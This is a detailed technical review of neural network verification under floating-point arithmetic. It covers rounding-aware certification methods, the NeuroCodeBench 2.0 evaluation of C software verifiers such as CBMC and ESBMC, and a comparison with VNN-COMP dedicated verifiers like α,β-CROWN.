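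*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* traces part of the problem to how researchers exchange networks. A verifier usually analyses an ONNX file, and there is no translation from that file back to the original implementation. Most publications still assume that the guarantee also holds for the implementation. The paper cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference across a whole image recognition pipeline. Those figures include effects of training, camera noise and image processing, so they are weak evidence of how often rounding alone would break a proof.

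### Repairing the real-valued proof

So far, the argument shows only that verification must account for finite precision. Dedicated methods can do this too, without analysing any C code.

Murray's repair starts from the margin m(x), the winning class's lead over a rival. In real arithmetic, moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant. If m(x) is greater than L·ε, the rival's score therefore stays lower. This reasoning does not work directly in floating point, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

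Murray therefore keeps the constant for the real-valued network and adds two rounding allowances. Let m̂ be the margin that the floating-point program computes, x the original input, and x′ any permitted variation of it. Then

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂
 ≥ m(x) − L·ε − E₂
 ≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − L·ε − E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every permitted x′. The first step goes from floating point to real numbers, the second uses the Lipschitz constant, and the third returns to floating point. If the last line is positive for every rival class, no permitted input changes the prediction. For example, with a margin of 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.2, the real-valued check leaves 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 for rounding error. The input still passes if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.03, but not if they are both 0.06.

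The allowances come from a standard result about sums. If a neuron adds n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from a tiny correction for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The limit holds for every order of addition, so the certifier can use it whichever order the device uses. For a neuron that takes all 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is about 0.02% of the sum of absolute values in single precision and about 350% in 16-bit floating point. The 16-bit limit is useless, and Murray's method certifies nothing in that format.

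The guarantee covers every single-precision input within the chosen distance, and it includes a proof that no calculation overflows. Its cost is that fewer inputs pass the check. Before deployment, an engineer can recover some of them by also running the network in double precision and measuring the actual error at x. These are the percentages of test inputs certified in single precision:

| Test set | Real arithmetic | Floating point | With measurements |
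|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The 62-class network for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only about one percentage point, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes that loss to the inputs. Rounding errors grow with the magnitude of the input vector, which is about 207 times that of the perturbation for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the 62-class network.

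The check takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, or up to 16 with measurements. Each network first needs a preparation step of at most about three minutes. An older tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding in the deployed network, but its single-precision analysis verified almost nothing on four of the five image models. Even when Murray modified it to undercount rounding, it could no longer verify most of what it had verified using real arithmetic on three of them.

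Murray's method requires activation functions that floating point computes exactly, such as ReLU, so it excludes the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. It does not model fused operations or special hardware routines. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

Szász's group is working on bounds that hold for any order of addition. According to Szász, two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, can handle the networks on which the earlier tools gave wrong results. In February 2026 the group was still preparing this work for publication and had given no figures for running time or for how many properties the tools can prove.

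### Building the error into the specification

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) take another approach, designed for networks that control machines. They first prove that the machine stays safe even if every control command is off by up to some amount δ. They then generate fixed-point code whose error never exceeds δ.

The paper's introductory example is a robot that drives towards a wall and chooses a new speed at fixed intervals. In real arithmetic, it is safe to pick any speed that would not take the robot past the wall before the next decision. But if the robot is already touching the wall and can only move forwards, any positive rounding error in its speed causes a collision, so a more precise number format would not fix this strategy. Braking earlier only delays the problem, because further errors can still push the robot into the wall. If the robot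 can also reverse, it can correct for the error, and a safe strategy exists.

The same weakness appeared in a published design for adaptive cruise control, which assumed that the car could always brake at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues had to revise it before they could prove it safe under error. They then verified a cruise control network with 256 ReLU neurons and over 12,000 parameters, a second version that chooses between three actions, and two networks that issue collision warnings to aircraft.

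The guarantee has no time limit, whereas a robustness proof covers a single prediction. Allowing for error increased the verification time from 2 to 9 minutes for the first cruise control network, and by less than half for each of the others. Generating the fixed-point code took 1.5 to 2 hours per network. Tuning the width of each variable saved only 2% to 6% of the bits in these networks.

The method requires a model of the machine and its surroundings that someone has already proved safe. It also relies on nnenum, a dedicated verifier that, according to Murray, assumes real arithmetic in its own calculations. Rounding inside the verifier could therefore still invalidate one step of the proof.

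These repairs weaken the argument that code checking is the only option. They do not replace code checking entirely, because none of them shows that an existing C program reads its arrays correctly or passes its inputs to the network in the right order. Code checking can detect such errors if the third premise holds.

### From the C source to the running program

A software verifier analyses C source, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The two can behave differently even when the compiler has no bugs.

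Suppose a neuron's single input and its weight are both 1 + 2⁻¹², and its bias is −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. In single precision this rounds to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, and adding the bias gives 0. A processor with a fused multiply-add instruction rounds only once, after the addition, and returns 2⁻²⁴. The assertion that the neuron outputs 0 therefore holds in the verifier's formula, which rounds after each operation, but fails on this processor.

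An engineer can prevent this by turning off fusing. Other compiler options can also invalidate a proof. GCC's `-ffast-math`, for example, lets the compiler reorder sums that the proof assumes are computed in source order. A formally verified compiler such as CompCert offers more assurance, because it comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source program.

The mathematics library and the processor's settings can also change a program's results, even when the source and compiler stay the same. For example, a program can switch the processor to a mode that replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this on the CPU, and ran the networks through a simpler program instead.

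The third premise is strongest for a single-threaded program on a microcontroller. The device runs the same C file that the engineer verified, and the processor adds the products one at a time in a fixed order. The order rarely matters with fixed-point arithmetic. The engineer chooses the compiler and its options, and can include the source code of any math functions in the verification. The remaining risks are a fault in the compiler or processor and a wrong verdict from the verifier.

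In GPU inference, by contrast, the engineer usually runs a model file through a library and never compiles a C version of the network. The library may merge a convolution with the layer that follows it, or switch between loops, matrix multiplication, Winograd and Fourier methods depending on the workload. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that PyTorch and Keras let users fix the method but ONNX Runtime does not. The order of additions within a sum can also change from run to run.

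A C program with a simple loop describes only one of these calculations. An engineer could try to prove that the others give equivalent results, but Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove different matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

The GPU can be made to behave predictably, but *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network results within a tolerance, reports that reproducible operator libraries significantly reduce performance and take significant engineering work. It also mentions tools such as FPRev that can find the order in which a system adds numbers. An engineer could copy that order into the C code, but the proof would apply only while the order stayed the same.

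Jia and Rinard suggest using quantization to remove the rounding differences. If every input to a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀·s₁. As long as the hardware's error is less than half of s₀·s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/64, the multiples are 1/4096 apart, so rounding removes any error below about 0.00012. All implementations that stay within this limit get the same sum, whatever order they add the terms in.

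Without such a scheme, bounds that hold for every order of addition suit a GPU better than an exact model of one order. Even those bounds can fail for a Winograd convolution, which does not compute a neuron's sum directly. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. For a proof about C code, the engineer would need to record at least the compiler and its options, the math library and the processor's rounding settings.

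## How accurate software verifiers are on neural network code

A proof is worthless if the verifier returned the wrong verdict, even if the engineer matches the compiler, mathematics library and processor settings to the C file. To measure how often verifiers are wrong, researchers need programs whose correct verdicts they know from another source. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 provides 912 such programs. Manino and colleagues published it in October 2025 with a test of eight software verifiers, and revised the results in 2026. All five researchers help develop ESBMC, one of the eight verifiers, but they did not change it for the study.

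### Tasks with known answers

The tasks range from single functions to networks with about 170,000 parameters:

| Category | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 42 | 16 | exhaustive testing |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | exhaustive testing |
| Neural layers | 43 | 43 | construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction |
| SAT ReLU networks | 48 | 48 | construction |
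| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | exhaustive testing |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction |
| Probability density | 22 | 13 | VNN-COMP |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | VNN-COMP |
| Total | 450 | 462 | |

Because about half the tasks are unsafe, a tool that guessed would be right about half the time.

In *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, Manino shows one of the smallest tasks, which asserts that `tanhf(x)` is never more than 1. Trying every 32-bit input settles such a task. Monotonicity involves two inputs, and there are far too many pairs to test, but comparing each input with the next larger 32-bit value is enough, because if no single step upwards lowers the result, no larger step can.

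The networks that approximate a polynomial also have only one input. The team ran each network on every float from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion values, to find where its error was largest. The properties cover an interval of width 0.1 around that point.

Exhaustive testing is impossible with many inputs, so the programs in other categories are designed around a known answer. The layer tasks have 2 to 10 elements and use simple facts about each layer. For example, a linear layer returns its input unchanged if its weight matrix is the identity. The Hopfield networks have no negative weights, so in real arithmetic a larger input never gives a smaller output. Two runs, with every free input set to −1 and then to 1, therefore give the full range of each output. But half of these networks use SoftSign, which is not quite monotone in single precision, so a label could be wrong if the asserted limit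 has no slack.

The architecture of the Lipschitz-bounded networks keeps their Lipschitz constant at 1, so the outputs at two points never differ by more than the distance between those points. Each of the k inputs may vary by up to 0.1 in either direction from a central point. The farthest corner of this box is 0.1√k from the centre, so the output can rise by at most 0.1√k above its value there. With four inputs, that is 0.2. The safe tasks assert that the output rises by no more than this amount, or two or four times this amount. For the unsafe tasks, the team tried ten million random inputs and set limits based on the highest output it found.

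For the two categories from VNN-COMP, rerunning known counterexamples confirmed the unsafe labels, while the 125 safe labels rely on other verifiers.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

The SAT ReLU tasks show how a network can have a known answer and still be hard to verify. Each one encodes a formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and". This small formula has three clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂)

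If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, only x₁ = x₂ = 1 satisfies it.

Every clause becomes one ReLU neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The weight is −1 for a plain variable and +1 for a negated one. The bias is 1 minus the number of negated variables.

| Clause | Neuron | Outputs 1 at (x₁, x₂) = |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∨ x₂ | ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | (0, 0) |
| x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (0, 1) |
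| ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (1, 0) |

The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 when no clause is false.

The inputs are floats between 0 and 1, so they can also be fractions. A second output detects this:

y₂ = x₁ − ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + x₂ − ReLU(2x₂ − 1)

The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals x when x is at most one half, and 1 − x when it is larger. It is therefore zero only at 0 and 1, and y₂ is zero only if both inputs are whole numbers. The assertion says that no input gives a satisfying assignment:

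```c
__VERIFIER_assert(!(y1 >= 1.0f && y2 <= 0.0f));
```

The input (1, 1) violates it, so this task is unsafe.

Adding the clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ rules out (1, 1) as well, so the formula has no solution and the task becomes safe. The clause adds the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Without y₂, the task would still be unsafe, because at (0.5, 0.5) all four neurons output 0 and y₁ is 1. But y₂ is also 1 there, so the assertion holds.

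The construction adapts one that Katz and colleagues used in 2017 to prove that neural network verification is NP-complete. Manino and colleagues found that the original test for whole numbers accepts every value between 0 and 1, so they replaced it with the one above.

Rounding can make even the new test inaccurate. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2⁻³⁰, single precision rounds x₁ + x₂ to 1, so a program that adds the inputs first computes y₂ = 0 even though x₂ is not a whole number. The answer does not change, because the input is so close to (1, 0) that the neuron for the false clause still outputs almost exactly 1.

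Manino and colleagues generate a formula with no solution by starting from x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ and repeatedly replacing a clause with two longer ones, one that adds an extra variable and one that adds its negation. Splitting both starting clauses on x₂ gives the four-clause example. For a formula with a solution, they pick an assignment and add random clauses that it satisfies. The formulas have 5 to 144 variables and up to six times as many clauses, and the largest needs 1,152 hidden neurons. They also prepared a version for VNN-COMP 2025.

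### What the eight tools answered

Manino and colleagues tested the tools as an expert user would, running unmodified versions from the 2024 SV-COMP competition with the settings that each tool's developers had chosen. Each task could use up to 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processor cores.

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes how SV-COMP scores its tools. A tool gains 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correct report of a violation, and loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. The last column below shows the results scored this way, assuming that every correct counterexample would pass the competition's separate validation step.

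| Tool | Correct: safe | Correct: unsafe | Wrong: safe | Wrong: unsafe | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 | 26 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 | −1,499 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 | 55 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 | 15 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 238 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 | −247 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 | −1,153 |
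| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 | −147 |

On average, a tool answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% wrongly, and gave no definite answer on the other 86%. Across all the tools, more than one in five definite answers were wrong (225 of 1,018).

CBMC had by far the most correct answers, 371, but would have had the lowest score. ESBMC was second with 162 correct answers and made no mistakes. The other three tools without mistakes, 2LS, CPAchecker and DIVINE, gave only 60 definite answers between them, too few to show that they are reliable.

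Of the 753 "unsafe" verdicts, 215 were false alarms, while only 10 of the 265 "safe" verdicts were wrong. All ten came from PeSCo, which gave 34 "safe" verdicts, so nearly a third of those were wrong. These errors are more serious than false alarms, because an engineer can expose a false alarm by running the program on the reported input, but has no similar check for a "safe" verdict.

ESBMC made no mistakes, but this may partly be because its developers had written about two thirds of the tasks for the first version of the benchmark. They published those tasks before the 2024 competition, so developers of the other tools could study them too. ESBMC also made no mistakes on the newer tasks, where its correct answers included 72 on neural layers and 32 on SAT and Lipschitz-bounded networks. Its record therefore cannot come only from fixing known cases.

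Most inconclusive results were timeouts or out-of-memory failures. In others, the tool stopped at a feature it did not support. CPAchecker, for example, rejected programs that call `memset`, a standard function for filling memory. A setting named in the error message would enable this call, so a specialist could probably get more conclusive results from CPAchecker than the competition settings did.

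The verifiers returned nearly all their wrong verdicts within the first few seconds, but correct ones throughout the 15 minutes.

### Wrong verdicts without library calls

CBMC raised 24 false alarms on the SAT ReLU networks. Manino and colleagues ran the programs on the inputs CBMC reported, and the outputs satisfied the assertions, so the counterexamples were spurious. CBMC's treatment of functions such as `expf` cannot explain these false alarms, because the networks don't call any such functions.

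All ten of PeSCo's wrong proofs also concern SAT ReLU networks. The team built each of these formulas around a satisfying assignment, so a counterexample certainly exists. PeSCo answered none of the 96 SAT tasks correctly.

The study did not search the verifiers' code for faults, so the causes of their errors are unknown. The only clue it found is that CBMC's counterexamples tended to contain zeros and NaNs. The SAT tasks restrict every input to the range from 0 to 1, which excludes NaN, so a counterexample with a NaN input would violate the harness's assumptions. An engineer can check for this before looking at the output.

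Running the program on every counterexample would make CBMC much more useful. This would eliminate all 121 false alarms on the benchmark, provided that the program runs with the same arithmetic and library that the labels assume. It might also eliminate some of the 305 correct "unsafe" verdicts, because a tool can report a spurious counterexample for a program that also has a real one. Only CBMC and ESBMC printed complete counterexamples, so this check is not possible with the other six tools.

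### From single layers to whole networks

The size of the program explains much of the difference between categories, but not all of it. This table gives the number of correct answers from the three most successful tools, with wrong answers in brackets, and the average share of tasks that all eight tools solved:

| Category | Tasks | CBMC | ESBMC | Pinaka | Average solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
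| Neural layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 59 (13) | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 19 (36) | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 22 (33) | 16% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 55 | 16 | 14 | 9.8% |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 1 | 7.6% |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 45 | 6 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
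| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Layers were easier to verify than single functions, even though their code does more. Only 44% of the layer tasks call the mathematics library, a much lower share than in the other two categories.

For whole networks, the average dropped below 10% in every category, and CBMC gave 257 of the 312 correct answers. At least 191 of these were counterexamples, because CBMC gave only 66 correct "safe" verdicts in the entire benchmark. It was the only tool to solve any reinforcement learning tasks, and it made no mistakes on them. No tool solved any of the probability density tasks, where the networks have two or three hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons.

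Manino and colleagues studied the limits in detail only for ESBMC, because it solved the most tasks without an error. The limits came early:

- On the Lipschitz-bounded networks, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks, and 10 of these had layers of four neurons. On wider networks it found some counterexamples but proved nothing safe. By the formula that the researchers give for network size, its proofs therefore cover networks with at most 77 parameters.
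- On the SAT ReLU networks, it solved all 12 tasks with five variables and four of those with eight. The largest network with eight variables has 706 parameters. Safe tasks took considerably longer than unsafe ones and were the first to time out.
- On the polynomial networks, it solved the six simplest of the 96 tasks.

Properties of the Lipschitz-bounded networks were largely harder to decide when the limit was close to the network's true maximum, and ESBMC solved only one task with either of the two closest limits. The polynomial networks did not show this expected pattern, and whether a counterexample existed mattered more.

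The polynomial tasks are a weak argument for formal verification, because exhaustive testing had already solved them all and CBMC solved fewer than half of them in 15 minutes each. Exhaustive testing is feasible here because an interval of width 0.1 between 1 and 2, for example, contains only about 840,000 single-precision numbers, and a simple loop can run a small network on each of them. A verifier becomes necessary when there are too many input combinations to test, as in the formation-flying network, which has eight inputs, but the tools had the most trouble with networks of this kind.

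Not every software verifier has ESBMC's limits. On the Lipschitz-bounded and polynomial networks, CBMC solved 100 of 204 tasks without an error, compared with ESBMC's 22. However, CBMC raised false alarms on other tasks, so an engineer would still have to check each counterexample.

### How a benchmark exposed old errors

In 2023, Manino and colleagues used the first version of NeuroCodeBench to test six verifiers that had done well in that year's SV-COMP, with 6 GB of memory and two processor cores per task. All six gave a high proportion of wrong answers.

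Developers could study these tasks before the 2024 competition, and wrong verdicts fell sharply. Some developers told the team informally that they had fixed many errors in response. The tools improved, but they may still fail on tasks their developers haven't seen. The second version of the benchmark had a smaller effect in the 2026 competition.

ESBMC's own history shows how misleading a count of correct answers can be. Manino and colleagues recovered its competition versions from 2018 onwards and ran them all on the 912 tasks:

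| Version | Correct | Wrong: safe | Wrong: unsafe | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 | 719 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 | 619 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 | 623 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 | 586 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 | 176 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 | 181 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 | 671 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 798 |

The 2023 version of ESBMC gave the most correct answers, but it also gave 295 wrong ones. An internal investigation traced the jump in "safe" verdicts from 2022 onwards to a fault in ESBMC's k-induction, which nobody had noticed until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared.

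The fault also produced correct answers by accident, since about half the tasks are safe. ESBMC's correct "safe" verdicts fell from 345 in 2023 to 76 in 2024, so most of the earlier ones probably lacked a sound proof. Any test that compares only verdicts can count such accidental answers as correct.

The 85 false alarms in the 2023 version had a different main cause. According to Menezes and colleagues, older versions of ESBMC let mathematical functions return arbitrary values, as CBMC does. Version 7.4, which its developers entered in 2024, included code for many common functions and gave no wrong verdicts on the first version of the benchmark.

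The 2025 version solved 69 more tasks than the 2024 version but reported ten unsafe programs as safe. The 2026 version made no mistakes, but solved only about as many tasks as the 2018 version and ran out of time on all the others. Manino and colleagues do not explain the drop in solved tasks. They describe progress over the years as uneven but constant, which fits the decline in wrong verdicts better than the number of correct verdicts.

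Official competition results do not show how accurate verifiers are on neural network code alone, because they combine neural networks with other programs. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* lists the neural network files as one of several sets in the floating-point category. In SV-COMP's *13th Competition on Software Verification* (2024), ESBMC came second in that category with 853 points, behind BRICK with 858, while CBMC scored −254.

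SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) gives these scores for the same category, out of a possible 2,371:

| Tool | Points |
|---|---|
| ESBMC | 1,009 |
| VeriAbsL | 876 |
| BRICK | 828 |
| CPAchecker | 824 |
| UAutomizer | 757 |
| 2LS | 637 |
| PeSCo | 547 |
| DIVINE | 280 |
| Pinaka | −351 |
| CBMC | −785 |

ESBMC had the highest score, but its 114 correct answers in the researchers' own run would earn only 173 points. If it did about as well on the competition's machines, most of its points came from other floating-point programs. The same is probably true of 2LS, whose 2024 version gave definite answers to just 14 of the 912 neural network tasks.

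The category also cannot contain all of NeuroCodeBench 2.0 with its published labels, because the benchmark has 462 unsafe tasks and only 429 of the category's 1,400 tasks are unsafe. CBMC and Pinaka took part as inactive tools, without support from their developers, so nobody prepared them for the new tasks.

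## Comparison with dedicated neural network verifiers: coverage and scale

Dedicated verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. The largest network in the 2025 edition had 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), about 800 times as many as the largest network in NeuroCodeBench 2.0. But the two kinds of tool check different things, so their coverage has to be compared as well as their scale.

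### What each kind of tool can check

| | Software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC | Dedicated verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | whatever the C code uses: floating point, integers, fixed point | usually real numbers |
| Layers | anything a converter can write in C | dense, convolutional, pooling, residual and recurrent layers, some transformers |
| Activation functions | ReLU exactly, others only with a model of the mathematics library | ReLU exactly, and in some tools linear bounds on the sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent or sine |
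| Properties | any condition in C, including several runs or networks | VNN-LIB inequalities, with several networks since version 2.0 |
| Memory errors | yes, if the checks are on | no |
| Counterexamples | inputs and every intermediate value (CBMC and ESBMC) | inputs, which the competition reruns in ONNX Runtime |
| Checkable proofs | witnesses that other software verifiers examine | certificates from Marabou and some research tools |

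The entry for number formats has exceptions. PyRAT's developers describe its bounds as sound in floating point. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains traffic sign classifiers whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to −1 and 1. Only α,β-CROWN scored on it, finding counterexamples for 43 of the 45 tasks but producing no proofs.

Software verifiers accept more kinds of program, and some VNN-COMP benchmarks show why this matters. One concerns learned indexes, networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks, in which the first prediction determines which network runs next. In C, that choice would be an ordinary `switch` statement, but dedicated tools could not handle it. The benchmark therefore uses one larger network trained to replace the tree, and a proof about the replacement does not carry over to the original.

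Other teams kept the network but added part of the property to it. A power grid benchmark checks whether predicted settings satisfy physical constraints that involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the team added layers that calculate how far each constraint is violated. In an aircraft taxiing benchmark, the permitted output depends on the input, so the team added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. These changes preserve the property's meaning, but an engineer has to get them right, as with a harness in C.

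Dedicated tools are also less general in practice than they appear in the table. The networks in the VNN-COMP benchmark devoted to vision transformers are image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Two other benchmarks include vision transformers in larger networks, but those networks have only four or five inputs.

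### Certificates for "safe" verdicts

A certificate records the proof behind a "safe" verdict in a form that a much simpler program can check, so an engineer has to take much less on trust.

For example, the property for the small network from the first section is that f ≥ 2.4 whenever x₁ is between 0.7 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.5. The proof splits on the sign of 2x₁ − 3x₂.

If the sign is positive or zero, the output is 3x₁ + x₂. Multiplying x₁ ≥ 0.7 by 3 and adding x₂ ≥ 0.4 gives

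3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5.

If the sign is negative, the output is x₁ + 4x₂, and 3x₂ − 2x₁ is greater than 0. Multiplying that inequality by 4/3, multiplying x₁ ≥ 0.7 by 11/3, and adding the results gives

x₁ + 4x₂ > 2.56.

The certificate consists of the case split and the multipliers, which are 3 and 1 for one case and 4/3 and 11/3 for the other. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but the checker only multiplies and adds. If the checker uses exact fractions, neither a bug nor a rounding error in the verifier can make it accept a false proof.

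Marabou can produce certificates of this kind, but they can become very large, because a proof with a million cases needs a million sets of multipliers. They also concern the real-valued network, so the objections about rounding in the deployed program still apply.

Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. SV-COMP already penalises verdicts without a valid proof, but other software verifiers check those proofs. Manino and colleagues point out that these checkers could also give wrong results on neural network code, so they compared verdicts only with known answers.

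### Results from VNN-COMP 2025

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430), PyRAT (1,228) and CORA (987). It solved 2,575 of about 2,700 tasks. That total says little about scale, because 1,080 of the tasks concern two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. The results for individual benchmarks are more useful:

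| Benchmark | Parameters | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logical formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 153 |
| CIFAR-100 (residual networks) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet (residual network) | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
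| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task for VGG-16, the largest network, but left more than a third of the transformer tasks unsolved. Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so most neurons probably keep the same sign. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet teams made their benchmarks harder by removing tasks that a quick bound calculation could prove. The transformer team removed those tasks too, along with tasks that had an easily found counterexample.

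Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with a method that uses a verifier's bounds, and the CORA benchmark includes networks trained to be easier to verify. A network of the same size trained without verification in mind may be much harder.

Most VNN-COMP teams also had more powerful hardware. They chose a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a graphics processor, while each software verifier in the NeuroCodeBench study had four cores and 15 GB of memory. However, VNN-COMP's time limits were shorter, at 116 seconds per task for ACAS Xu and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100, compared with 15 minutes of processor time in the NeuroCodeBench study.

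Dedicated tools make mistakes too. The organisers scored the competition twice, because some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they recorded these numbers of incorrect results or missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing |
|---|---|
| SobolBox | 437 |
| CORA | 20 |
| NNV | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 17 |
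| PyRAT | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 |

SobolBox tests a sample of inputs, so its "safe" verdicts were not proofs. NNV's errors were all on CIFAR-100, where it reported 190 of the 200 tasks as safe. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Most of the errors by CORA and NeuralSAT came from SoundnessBench, a set of 50 tasks that each contain a deliberately hidden counterexample. CORA reported 18 of the tasks as safe, and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but the α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark.

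Except for SobolBox's, these error rates are far below those of the software verifiers, where more than one in five definite answers were wrong. The comparison somewhat favors the dedicated tools because most VNN-COMP tasks have no known answer, so a wrong proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

### Why linear bounds go further than bits

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on a design that combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The small network can illustrate both techniques.

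In the first section, interval arithmetic could establish only that f is at least 2.3. Linear bounds do better because they keep each neuron's dependence on the inputs. The first neuron's sum, u = 2x₁ − 3x₂, has an uncertain sign. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(u) is at least αu. The second ReLU never changes its input, so

f ≥ α(2x₁ − 3x₂) + x₁ + 4x₂ = (1 + 2α)x₁ + (4 − 3α)x₂.

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 2.3 + 0.2α. Setting α = 0 gives the interval bound again, while α = 1 gives 2.5, which proves f ≥ 2.4 without any case split. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for adjustable slopes like this one, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes weights.

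Some properties still need a split. Suppose the engineer wants to prove f ≤ 2.93. The best straight line above the ReLU between u = −0.1 and u = 0.4 is 0.8u + 0.08, so

f ≤ 0.8(2x₁ − 3x₂) + 0.08 + x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.6x₁ + 1.6x₂ + 0.08 ≤ 2.96.

This bound is slightly too loose. Branch and bound considers the two signs of u separately. If u is at least zero, f equals 3x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.9. If u is negative, f equals x₁ + 4x₂, which is at most 2.8. Both bounds are below 2.93, which completes the proof. In a large network, the tool repeats this only where the bounds remain inconclusive, and it may test several neurons before selecting one to split.

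Each step takes little computation. For the formation-flying network with 69,632 weights, computing an interval for every neuron takes about 140,000 multiplications. Linear bounds take more, but they consist of matrix products, which graphics processors are built to compute, and can be computed for many cases at once. The bit-level formula for the same network needs roughly 270 million clauses for the multiplications alone, and the solver must then search for a solution.

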